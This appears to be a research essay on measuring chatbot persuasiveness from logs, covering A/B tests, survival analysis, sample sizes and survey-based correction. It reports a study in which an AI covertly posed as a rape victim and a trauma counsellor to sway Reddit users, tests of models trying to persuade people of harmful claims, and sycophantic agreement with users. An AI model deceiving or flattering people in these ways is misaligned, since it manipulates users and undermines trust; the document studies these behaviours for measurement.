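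The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, discarding those no longer on the forum. This would inflate the AI's rates if unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, but it can't explain the AI's whole lead over humans. If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the discarded posts had produced none, the rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, more than twice the human rate. Hackenburg and colleagues have also now found that AI out-persuades experts in randomised experiments with measured attitudes, which makes the direction of the result easier to believe.

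The posters had not agreed to take part and were not told that an AI was writing to them. The AI also used false identities. Linch lists comments in which it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The team said it had reviewed all the comments, so somebody presumably approved these. The Zurich paper doesn't mention the false identities. It reports that users never suggested an AI might be behind the accounts, and warns that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

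The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators about the study, and the moderators informed its 3.8 million members in April 2025. Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025). The moderators said it was wrong and rejected the excuse that no one had done such an experiment before (Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). The researchers had left their names off the draft. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university later issued a formal warning, which a commenter in the online discussion *Unauthorized Experiment on r/changemyview Involving AI-generated Comments* thought too mild. The researchers then abandoned the study (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*).

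### Why the two percentiles differ

In the Forethought article, Linch compares the OpenAI and Zurich results. GPT-4o was at about the 78th percentile when contractors rated its arguments, and at the 98th when it argued with real posters. Linch treats the gap as some evidence that typical experiments understate what models can do. It could also mean that raters underestimate how persuasive AI is.

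Both figures are based on the original documents but need correcting. The 78.1 is from September 2024, and OpenAI put a newer GPT-4o at 80 to 90 three months later. The Zurich paper has two results near 98, neither of them for GPT-4o alone. One is for generic comments compared with all users, and the other is for personalised comments compared with experts.

The larger problem is that the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI compared individual replies with one another, whereas the Zurich team compared the AI's average success with the average success of each user. We can see how much this matters by applying OpenAI's definition to the Zurich deltas. Take one generic AI comment and one human comment at random:

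- The AI comment wins a delta and the human one doesn't in 16.3 per cent of pairs (0.168 × 0.973).
- The human comment wins and the AI one doesn't in 2.2 per cent (0.027 × 0.832).
- The other 81.4 per cent are ties, nearly all because neither comment wins.

If half the ties count for each side, the AI scores 57 (16.3 + 40.7). That puts its comments at the 57th percentile by OpenAI's method, compared with the 98th by the Zurich team's.

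The 78 and 98 per cent results could likewise describe models of the same ability. Individual replies probably vary more than users' averages do, because one user's replies differ in quality. If they vary twice as much and the grades follow a bell curve, a model with a 78 per cent chance of beating a random human reply would have a higher average than about 98 per cent of users.

The human replies may have differed too. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose its "persuasive human responses". If it picked comments that had won deltas, its models were compared with much stronger human replies than the AI in Zurich was, because about 97 per cent of the human comments in the Zurich baseline won no delta. The Zurich team also posted only the best of 16 drafts, and its AI could invent personal experience. Personalisation explains little of the gap, because the generic comments did nearly as well as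 the personalised ones.

To find out whether raters underestimate persuasion, a researcher would have to keep the replies the same and change only who judges them. One way to do this without new deception would be to have raters grade human comments from Tan and colleagues' dataset and check how well their grades predict the deltas.

Linch thinks the false identities used in the Zurich experiment, such as that of a trauma counsellor, make it more realistic in one respect, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. That is a good reason to take the experiment seriously as evidence about propaganda, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbots, whose users know they are talking to a machine.

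### What a company could copy

Private chats differ from the forum in several ways, and a company could remove only some of the differences.

| | r/ChangeMyView | Private chat | Could a company reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit award | A delta with an explanation | Whatever the user happens to write | Yes, with a button |
| Open-mindedness | A rule that moderators enforce | Varies from user to user | Partly, with a special mode for debates |
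| Competing replies | Often ten or more challengers | One model | Partly, by showing replies from two models |
| Visibility | Anyone can read the thread | The other side of the conversation is a machine | No, unless users publish their chats |

A "this changed my view" button would be the easiest to add. It would record some persuaded users who now leave without saying so, and counting clicks is simpler than interpreting remarks like "fair enough". The company could also copy the forum's rule that posters must explain their deltas. A sentence about what had changed would help distinguish a reversal from praise for a good point, although fewer people would click if they had to write one.

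A debate mode would ask users to state a claim, give their reasons and accept that they might be wrong. The company would not have to search millions of chats for invitations, which would remove the base-rate problem. But people who switch on a debate mode are probably more eager to argue than those who type "change my mind" in the middle of another conversation, so the results might not apply to most invited persuasion.

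Competing replies are valuable because researchers can compare two arguments made to the same person. A company could show a user answers from two models and ask which, if either, changed the user's view. But the user might be persuaded by the combination and credit only one. Forum posters can make the same mistake when several comments gradually reduce their confidence and they award a delta only to the last.

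Because the forum is public, some posters may award a delta to look open-minded, while others may withhold one to avoid being seen losing an argument. Private chats largely avoid both pressures. Chatbot users also know they are talking to an AI, and Tomaino found that people who believe this argue less and are more easily persuaded. For both reasons, a company shouldn't expect the forum's delta rates to carry over to its chatbot.

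Button clicks would still be self-reports, with most of the weaknesses of written concessions. They also wouldn't show who was already about to change their mind before the chat began. Tan and colleagues tested whether people could detect this openness from the original post. People who were shown one post whose author had awarded a delta and one whose author hadn't did no better than guessing. A program given the same kind of task would have ranked the two correctly only about 54 per cent of the time. Today's language models might do better, but a company would have to demonstrate that before using opening messages to correct for users' openness.

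## Comparing one model with another

Raw concession rates don't show which of two models from the same company is more persuasive, because the models have usually argued with different people about different subjects.

On ChatGPT, the model a user gets depends largely on what they pay. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, while people on more expensive plans can choose among several models and set how long the model thinks. Paying users may use the chatbot more, trust it more or be more used to arguing with it, any of which could affect how often they concede.

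The subject of a chat can also determine which model responds. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) described a router, software that automatically sent sensitive parts of conversations to particular models. A model that gets the most painful subjects will probably get fewer concessions from users, however well it argues.

Models also change while keeping the same name. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company could compare this year's concession rate with last year's, but its users and the news would have changed too. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common over time, but they could not establish why. A rising concession rate would be just as hard to explain.

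In this invented example, differences in topic reverse the models' ranking. Few users have firm views on the easy topic, such as whether to learn the piano or the guitar, but most do on the hard one, such as abortion.

| | Easy topic | Hard topic | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 270 of 900 (30%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |
| Model B | 36 of 100 (36%) | 72 of 900 (8%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |

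Model B does better on both topics, yet its overall rate is less than half of Model A's, because nine-tenths of its chats are about abortion. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Giving the two topics equal weight removes it:

Model A: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

Model B: 0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 8% = 22%

B leads on each topic, so it would also lead overall with any other weights, as long as they were the same for both models. But if B's rate on the easy topic were 25 per cent, the ranking would depend on the weights. A would lead with equal weights (17.5 against 16.5 per cent), and B would lead if the hard topic had four-fifths of the weight (11.4 against 10 per cent). In that case, the company should publish the rate for each topic and say which mix of chats its overall figure describes.

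### Letting chance choose the model

The users of two models differ in many ways besides topic, and a company can't list them all. The strongest remedy is to assign users to models at random, which companies call an A/B test. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before it launches an update. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran them for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each update, Meta randomly gave some users the new model and others the current one, typically with 10 per cent of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over a week.

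As in the survey experiments, random assignment makes large groups alike on average, so the company only has to run its classifiers on both groups' chats.

The comparison relies on the assignment actually being random. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, a 2026 paper on a programming assistant, describes a standard check of whether each group received its intended share of users, and found no mismatch in its own experiments. If a company planned equal groups but got 50,000 users in one and 52,000 in the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. One model might be crashing and losing some users' data, for example.

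Some users will also talk to a model they weren't assigned. For example, ChatGPT may switch to another model when someone reaches a usage limit. The company should still count those chats under the assigned model, because the heavy users who reach limits aren't typical, and removing them from one group would make the groups different again.

A company could instead randomise each conversation, so that the same person sometimes gets one model and sometimes the other. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this for AI agents that write software, and kept the same settings if a user returned to an old conversation. This method is less suitable for measuring persuasion, because Model A may weaken someone's belief on Monday before they talk to Model B on Tuesday. If they then give up the belief, the concession would count for B.

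A less obvious problem with assigning users to models is that the model can influence who invites an argument. A model that is fun to argue with may attract invitations from people who wouldn't have invited the other model to argue. Nie and colleagues' measure of "engagement depth" has a similar weakness, because it averages only over users who engaged. Suppose 100 users send ten messages each. A new model gets them to send 11 each, and also attracts 50 casual users who send two each. The average falls from ten to eight, although nobody is using the product less.

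The company can avoid this by choosing the model when a user invites a counter-argument. A classifier detects the invitation, and the software picks one of the two models at random to reply. Neither model has said anything about the subject yet, so neither can have affected which chats enter the comparison. The classifier must work in real time, and users may notice if the tone changes halfway through a conversation. Counting concessions per assigned user is simpler, but a model could then score higher by attracting more invitations as well as by arguing better.

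Random assignment shows which model wins more concessions, but not why. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that the user helps to write the conversation. In their example, a researcher randomly assigns a therapist and an internet troll to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it, so their own behaviour makes their conversations very different. Likewise, if chats with more statistics contain more concessions, the reason may be that users who ask for evidence get more statistics and are also easier to persuade. To find out whether instructing a model to use statistics makes it more persuasive, the company would have to randomise which chats get that instruction.

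An A/B test can also compare two models fairly but measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. An A/B test that counts concessions could mislead in a similar way if users concede more readily to a friendlier model without changing their minds. The company could check for this only by also asking users about their attitudes.

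### Using sudden version changes

If nobody has randomly assigned users to models, the next best evidence comes from a sudden change of version. People who argued with a chatbot on Tuesday are probably much like those who argued with it on Thursday. If the company replaced the model on Wednesday and the concession rate jumped, the new model is the likely cause, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

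*Large Language Lovers* (2026) analysed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 in this way, using posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It separated the immediate jump in sentiment and topics from any change in their trend. The same equation would work for concessions:

rate on day *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × after + *d* × after × (days since the change)

"After" is 0 before the new version arrives and 1 from then on. *b* is the existing trend, *c* is the jump, and *d* is the change in trend. The jump is better evidence about the model than *d*, because a trend can change for many reasons over several weeks.

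The sycophantic GPT-4o update has some of the features of a good natural experiment. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance, so users had no reason to behave differently, and it was later reversed. If concessions had risen with the update and fallen after the reversal, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But the timing was poor. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. That leaves roughly one weekend of data, and the previous weekend was Easter.

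Other launches have changed more than the model. When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default, it also removed the limit on free users' text chats, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. Free users could then argue for longer, which might produce more concessions even if the model's arguments were no better. GPT-6 launched in October with a new interface that can add diagrams and interactive tools to answers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Paying users got it a day before the rollout to free users began, too short a gap to be much use for comparison.

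It also matters whether users choose when to switch models. In WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, users could move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when they liked. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied 246 who did and found that their wording varied much more in their first sessions with GPT-4 than in their last ones with GPT-3.5. They seemed to be exploring again, like new users. Someone exploring a new model may well ask it to change their mind to see whether it can. A company should therefore check whether a jump in concessions persists after a few weeks.

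WildChat's operators also replaced versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without asking users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) used the dates of these changes to test whether newer versions narrow the range of ideas in users' writing about morality, politics and religion. On its main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three changes it could study. But only two of the six analyses that followed the same heavy users over time gave a statistically significant result. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and says AI companies could get better evidence by randomising.

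### Matching and weighting

Often two models have been in use side by side for months and nobody has randomised anything. The company then has to compare similar users. Equal weighting by topic, as in the example of Models A and B, is the simplest version. More generally:

adjusted rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all invited chats × model's concession rate in that group)

The groups can combine topic with the user's starting position, how firmly they state it, their language, and whether they have invited arguments before. With many characteristics, most groups will be nearly empty. The company can instead estimate the probability that each user would have the model they used, and weight each chat by one divided by that probability. If 20 per cent of students who argue about eating meat use Model A, each of their chats with A counts five times.

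The groups should depend only on what was known before the model first argued. The model affects how long and how friendly the chat is, so matching on either would remove part of the difference the company is trying to measure.

This method assumes that, within a group, the choice of model is unrelated to how persuadable the user is, which is doubtful. Two students might send the same opening message, but one has picked the most capable model because she wants to be challenged. Tan and colleagues found that neither people nor their program could predict well from a Reddit post whether its author would change their mind, so the company probably can't measure persuadability, the characteristic it most needs to match on.

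Each group also has to contain users of both models. On ChatGPT, free users can't use GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody can select Luna in ordinary chats. Weighting can't solve this, because there are no free users of Sol to compare with the free users of Luna. The company could look at people who upgraded, but those people chose when to upgrade.

A company that has run even one A/B test between two models can check how well its weighting works by using it to estimate the difference between those models from ordinary logs, then comparing the estimate with the test result. If they don't match, the company shouldn't trust the method for models it hasn't compared in an A/B test.

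### Models that don't argue

The comparison should include chats in which the model refused, stayed neutral or agreed with the user. Leaving them out can bias even a randomised comparison, because models tend to decline on particular subjects.

Suppose Models C and D each get 1,000 invitations, half on mild topics and half on sensitive ones. When either model argues, 24 per cent of users concede on mild topics and 8 per cent on sensitive ones. C always argues, while D argues only on mild topics and gets no concessions on sensitive ones.

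| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Chats in which it argued | 1,000 | 500 |
| Concessions | 160 | 120 |
| Rate in chats where it argued | 16% | 24% |
| Rate in all invited chats | 16% | 12% |
| Rate on mild topics | 24% | 24% |

C and D argue equally well, but D has avoided the hard cases. D therefore looks 50% more persuasive than C if the company counts only the chats in which the model argued. The rate over all invited chats correctly shows that C changes more users' stated views.

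The company should also report how often each model argued. To compare the quality of the arguments, it can send each user's invitation to both models offline, several times, and compare concession rates only for the invitations that both would respond to by arguing. This is fair because the selection depends on what the user wrote before getting a reply, not on how the real conversation went.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has a test that measures willingness to persuade separately from success. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, describe how it works:

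1. The model being tested gets an instruction to persuade someone of a statement. There are 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions about cake to serious crimes.
2. GPT-4o plays a user who starts out believing the statement very little, at between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale.
3. The two talk for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o, in a separate role, labels each of the model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not. Another program identifies refusals.

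For each model and category, the test gives the percentage of replies that tried to persuade, refused, or did neither. It doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind. All the models tried to persuade on harmless subjects, but they differed widely in how often they tried on the most harmful ones. GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of 100 clearly harmful statements, though it refused every time when asked for direct help with the same acts.

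The labels agreed with the majority view of three human researchers 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. Kowal and colleagues also tested whether the labelling model could grade the strength of a persuasion attempt. They told GPT-4o to persuade at a particular strength, and the labelling model identified that strength correctly 86 per cent of the time with two levels, 58 per cent with three, and 2 per cent with a hundred. A company studying chat logs should probably settle for a yes-or-no label too.

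The company would have to narrow the definition of a persuasion attempt, however. Kowal and colleagues count any content that appears to aim at "shaping, reinforcing, or changing" someone's beliefs, so a reply that strengthens the user's existing view would count even if the user had asked the model to challenge it. The company would also have to label every reply, because in their study attempts became less common over ten rounds as the conversations drifted onto other subjects or the model began to flatter the user.

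A model's willingness to persuade can change quickly between versions. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that after FAR.AI told Google about its results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 became more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), by the same team, found that Gemini 3 Pro then complied with almost every request. Gemini 3 attempted to persuade on the harmful topics about 90 per cent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on its high setting, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were near zero on both. A company should therefore separate chats by reasoning setting as well as by version.

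Chatbots may avoid arguing with users much more often by agreeing than by refusing. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues had a model play users who argued for one side of a question over five turns, in Brazilian Portuguese. They tested 13 chatbots on 38 topics, with one simulated user on each side. The typical chatbot ended up agreeing with both users on 79 per cent of topics. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 8 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick on 95 per cent. Chatbots refused in at most about 1 per cent of these debates.

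Those simulated users were pressing their own view and hadn't asked for opposition, so the figures should be lower when users do ask for it. But if models differ even half as much in that case, the difference in their willingness to argue could easily outweigh any difference in the quality of their arguments.

### Counting the turns

The original proposal's other measure was how many messages or how much text it takes to convince a user. The r/ChangeMyView results suggested that this can make a more persuasive model look slower. If Model A convinces 10 of 100 users in an average of three turns and Model B convinces 30 of 100 in an average of six, A scores better on this measure.

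*Fast Response or Silence* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in replies to comments on a social network for AI agents, and reported separately how often a reply came and how fast it came when it did. Another option is to count every unsuccessful chat as a fixed number of turns, say ten. Model A then averages 9.3 turns (10 users at three and 90 at ten) and Model B averages 8.8, which puts B slightly ahead. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, called the restricted mean survival time. The size of B's lead depends on the cap, so the company should choose the cap before looking at the results.

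Some chats are incomplete. If the company copies its logs at midnight while a user is on the third turn, it knows only that the user hadn't conceded by then. Statisticians call such a record censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they deal with it through survival analysis. Its best-known tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to AI conversations:

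*S*(*t*) = product over turns *i* up to *t* of (1 − *d*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of chats still going at turn *i*, *d*ᵢ is the number of concessions at that turn, and *S*(*t*) is the estimated share of users who remain unconvinced after turn *t*.

The estimate assumes that chats stop for reasons unrelated to the user's chance of being convinced. This holds in most tests of AI systems. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), for example, measured how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure, and stopped after eight turns. But chatbot users leave when they want to, often because the argument isn't working. This is called informative drop-out, and it can badly distort the result. The two models below win the same number of concessions at the same turns, but users get annoyed with the first one and leave.

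| Chats still going → concessions | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Users who conceded | Kaplan–Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying model | 100 → 5 | 50 → 5 | 20 → 4 | 14% | 31.6% |
| Patient model | 100 → 5 | 95 → 5 | 90 → 4 | 14% | 14% |

For the annoying model, the estimate is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), or 31.6 per cent. This assumes that users who left would have conceded at the same rate as those who stayed. A company that relied on this estimate would conclude that the model became more than twice as persuasive by driving users away.

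It is better to treat leaving as an outcome in its own right. The share of all invited users who have conceded by turn *t* is then:

*F*(*t*) = sum over turns *i* up to *t* of (*h*ᵢ × *G*ᵢ)

*G*ᵢ is the share of all invited chats still going at turn *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the chance that a user in one of them concedes at that turn. For the annoying model, the formula gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 14 per cent, which is correct. When every chat is complete, using the formula is the same as counting the concessions up to each turn and dividing by the number of invitations. The formula is more useful when some chats are censored, because the company can still use the turns it observed.

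The company can also adjust *h* for topic, using the kind of regression in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*:

log(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)) = *α*ₜ + *β* × model + topic

*α*ₜ allows the chance of a concession to vary from turn to turn, and *β* is the difference between the two models. This regression covers only users who are still talking, so the company needs a second regression for users leaving and must combine the two to get *F*.

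Turns also vary in length. If one model convinces a user with a single 600-word reply and another needs three 150-word replies, the first uses fewer turns but more words, and neither count shows which model is more persuasive. A company comparing two products shouldn't adjust for length, because long replies are part of how a model persuades. If it wants to know which model argues better at a given length, it should randomly assign length limits.

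It is also unclear whether fewer turns are better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than a single message. A model trained to get concessions quickly might lose part of that advantage.

### How many chats a comparison needs

Chance alone will make two equally persuasive models differ somewhat. The number of invited chats needed for each model is approximately:

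*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two concession rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference, in either direction, between equal models to 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 per cent. For rates of 6 and 7 per cent, *n* is 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0001, or about 9,500.

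If 1 chat in 10,000 is an invitation, the company has to search 95 million chats for each model. The requirement falls quickly as the difference grows:

| Concession rates | Invited chats per model | All chats per model |
|---|---|---|
| 6% and 6.5% | 36,800 | 368 million |
| 6% and 7% | 9,500 | 95 million |
| 6% and 8% | 2,550 | 26 million |
| 6% and 12% | 350 | 3.5 million |

These figures assume that the classifiers find every invitation. If they find 86 in 100, the 95 million becomes about 110 million.

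The largest companies could do this. The earlier rough estimate for ChatGPT was 180,000 invited chats a week. With 10 per cent of traffic in each group, as at Meta, each model would get 18,000 of these chats a week, and the company could distinguish 6 per cent from 7 per cent in about four days. A company with a hundredth of the traffic would need about a year, and would probably have replaced both models by then.

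The company will often need more chats than the formula gives. Chats from the same person tend to have similar outcomes, so ten chats from one user contain less information than ten from different users. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which tested a customer-support agent on about 17,500 conversations per group, therefore resampled customers, each with all their conversations, when calculating its margins of error. If users average three invited chats each and the outcomes of the same user's chats have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises by 60 per cent, to about 15,000. Comparing seven models takes 21 pairwise tests, and correcting strictly for that many roughly doubles the 9,500. A company that wants a separate answer for abortion or immigration needs the full number of chats on that subject alone.

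With too few chats, a test can miss a real difference between models. At 2,000 invited chats per model, it would miss the gap between 6 and 7 per cent three times out of four. Kowal and colleagues make a similar criticism of Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which said there was no evidence that the model was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. The odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. A company that wants to claim a new model is no more persuasive than the old one should say in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough chats to rule it out.

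## Checking the logs against measured attitudes

A randomised comparison can show that one model gets more concessions from users than another, but not that it changes more minds. To measure whether it does, a company has to ask some of its users what they think and link their answers to their chats.

### What companies have linked so far

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined logs, a survey and a randomised trial to study emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them, to find signs such as users seeking support or the model calling someone by a pet name. A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, and for about 400 users the researchers could compare the answers with the chats. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend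 had more chats containing affection or requests for support, which is some evidence that the classifiers worked.

In ordinary use, most of the classifiers flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as text chats. For the trial, the researchers gave people ChatGPT accounts for 28 days and randomly chose which accounts had the advanced voice mode. They found no clear evidence that voice users were more emotional. Their explanation for the difference in ordinary use is that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. However, many participants in the trial had set topics to discuss, which may have hidden a real effect. If open-minded users prefer one of a company's models, the company could similarly mistake their openness for the model's persuasiveness.

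Phang and colleagues didn't ask about political or moral opinions, or question people before and after a particular chat. Kalla's field experiment measured opinions, but it used a purpose-built chatbot. Anthropic has some of what it would need to compare Claude's chat logs with users' measured opinions. It launched a survey of users in April and plans to combine the monthly answers with data on how people use Claude, according to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Anthropic also has a tool that interviews users, and its terms let the company combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their usage and compare their answers over time.

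### A study of users who ask for an argument

A study of invited persuasion could recruit users who agree in advance to take part. When one of them asks for a counter-argument, software randomly selects whether that chat is surveyed. If it is, the user answers one attitude question, talks with Model A or Model B or has a neutral conversation, and then answers the question again afterward and a month later. A poor design choice at any of these steps could spoil the result.

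The company first has to decide what to tell people when they sign up. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the conversation reduced the model's persuasive effect by nearly half. A consent form that dwells on the dangers of persuasion might also reduce the effect. The company should describe the study plainly, in the same words for everyone, some time before the chat.

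People who agree may also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and offered them $20 for their chat histories. Only 237 shared them. The researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to share their chats and adjusts the results for that. An AI company already has the chats and needs only permission to link them, so more people might agree, but they would probably be people who trust the company.

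The company has to ask the first question after the user's request, because it doesn't know the subject until then, and before the model's reply, because that is when the model starts arguing. Software can turn the request into a claim, such as "Zoos should close", let the user correct it, and ask how strongly they agree on a scale from 0 to 100.

But answering the first question may alter the conversation. Someone who has just given a rating of 90 may defend it harder, while someone who hesitates over the slider may start to doubt their view. The company can check by leaving out the first question for a random half of the surveyed users. If they concede as often as the others and end up with similar attitudes, the question probably had little effect.

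The company also needs a neutral conversation to find out how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group talk about travel, and the control topics in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments included recycling and antibiotics. Those participants hadn't asked for anything else. A real user who asks for the case for zoos and gets a chat about travel will be annoyed, and may open another window and ask again. A balanced summary would be less annoying, but it contains arguments, so it might change minds too.

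The best compromise is probably to delay the argument until the user has had a short neutral chat and answered the second question. Users in the delayed group serve as a control for the immediate effect, but not for the effect a month later, because by then everyone has had the argument. If the company only wants to rank its models, it can compare A with B without a control group. Otherwise it could delay the argument for about a fifth of users, similar to the share in the petition experiments' control groups.

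The second question also needs a fixed time, because chats have no formal end. If the company waits for users to say they have finished, it will miss everyone who leaves without saying so. It could instead send the question an hour after the request, whatever has happened since.

Some users will answer to please the company or the model. The neutral group doesn't solve this, because its members were given no argument to agree with out of politeness. It may help to ask the question on a separate screen and promise that the model won't see the answer. Politeness should affect the answers less a month later, though more people will have stopped answering by then.

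### Users who don't answer

Missing answers are probably the most serious problem. In the petition experiments, only 4.0 and 2.9 per cent of people dropped out after random assignment, but they were paid. In the longer ChatGPT trial, which paid $100, 981 of 2,539 recruits finished. Unpaid users asked through a pop-up will presumably respond at lower rates.

A low response rate would do limited harm if users of every model were equally likely to answer the survey, whether or not they had changed their minds. But suppose Models A and B each persuade 200 of 1,000 users. With Model A, 60 per cent of the persuaded users answer, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. That gives 120 persuaded users among 360 answers, or 33 per cent. With Model B, 40 per cent of both groups answer, so the survey gives the correct figure of 20 per cent. Model A looks much more persuasive only because the users it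 persuaded were more likely to answer than the rest.

Researchers normally test whether drop-out differs between groups. The trial of AI warnings found no significant difference in any of three tests, though one came close (p = 0.064). Excluding the group with the nearly significant difference barely changed the main result. A company should run such tests too, but equal response rates don't prove that the same kinds of people answered in each group.

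The logs include the chats of users who ignored the survey, so the company can compare them with users who answered. If 12 per cent of respondents had conceded but only 5 per cent of non-respondents had, the company can give more weight to respondents who hadn't conceded. It still can't correct for differences that the chats don't reveal.

The survey doesn't have to be very large. If answers change with a standard deviation of 20 points and two models differ by 3 points, the number of completed surveys needed for each model is about:

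*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 3² ≈ 700

If one user in ten completes the survey, the company would need to ask 7,000 users of each model to get 700 completed surveys. To detect a difference of 1 point, it would need about 6,300 completed surveys per model, nine times as many.

### Correcting a large count with a small survey

The company will then have a few thousand survey answers and perhaps millions of chats that only a classifier has labelled. Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. The surveyed chats are used to estimate how far the classifier is wrong on average, and the company then corrects the total:

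corrected estimate = share flagged in all chats + average of (change − flag) in the surveyed chats

"Change" is 1 if the user's answers show a change of mind, for instance by crossing the middle of the scale, and 0 otherwise. "Flag" is 1 if the classifier marked the chat as containing a change of mind.

Suppose the classifier flags 8 per cent of a very large set of chats, and the company has survey answers for 1,000 of them:

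| Surveyed chats | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User changed their mind | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| User didn't | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

False positives make up 5 per cent of all surveyed chats, and false negatives make up 2 per cent. The average of (change − flag) is therefore (20 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or −3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8 − 3, or 5 per cent.

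But the survey alone gives the same answer, since 50 of the 1,000 users changed their minds. The classifier is only worth using if it makes the estimate more precise, and here it doesn't:

Survey alone: standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.69 points

With the correction: standard error = √((0.07 − 0.03²) ÷ 1,000) = 0.83 points

The 0.07 is the share of chats that the classifier got wrong. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when the surveyed sample is a small part of the whole, the method helps only if the variance of the flags is less than twice their covariance with the truth. Here the variance is 0.074 and twice the covariance is 0.052, so the company would have done better to ignore the classifier.

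Or it could trust the classifier less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = λ × share flagged in all chats + average of (change − λ × flag) in the surveyed chats

Setting λ to 0 gives the survey-only estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best value here is the covariance divided by the variance of the flags, 0.026 ÷ 0.0736 ≈ 0.35. The standard error then falls to 0.62 points, as if the company had surveyed about 1,240 chats instead of 1,000.

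A random sample will sometimes contain too many flagged chats by chance. The weighting can correct for this because the company knows how common flagged chats are in the whole archive, but it helps only as far as a flag predicts a change of mind. A better classifier would make the estimate much more precise. If false positives and false negatives each made up 1 per cent of chats, the standard error would be 0.45 points even with λ at 1, equivalent to surveying nearly 2,400 chats.

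The 5 per cent is the share of users who changed their minds, and it may include some who would have done so without the model's arguments. If 1 per cent of the neutral group also crossed the middle of the scale, the model's effect would be about 4 percentage points. The classifier can't measure that 1 per cent because it detects concessions, and the neutral group had no argument to concede.

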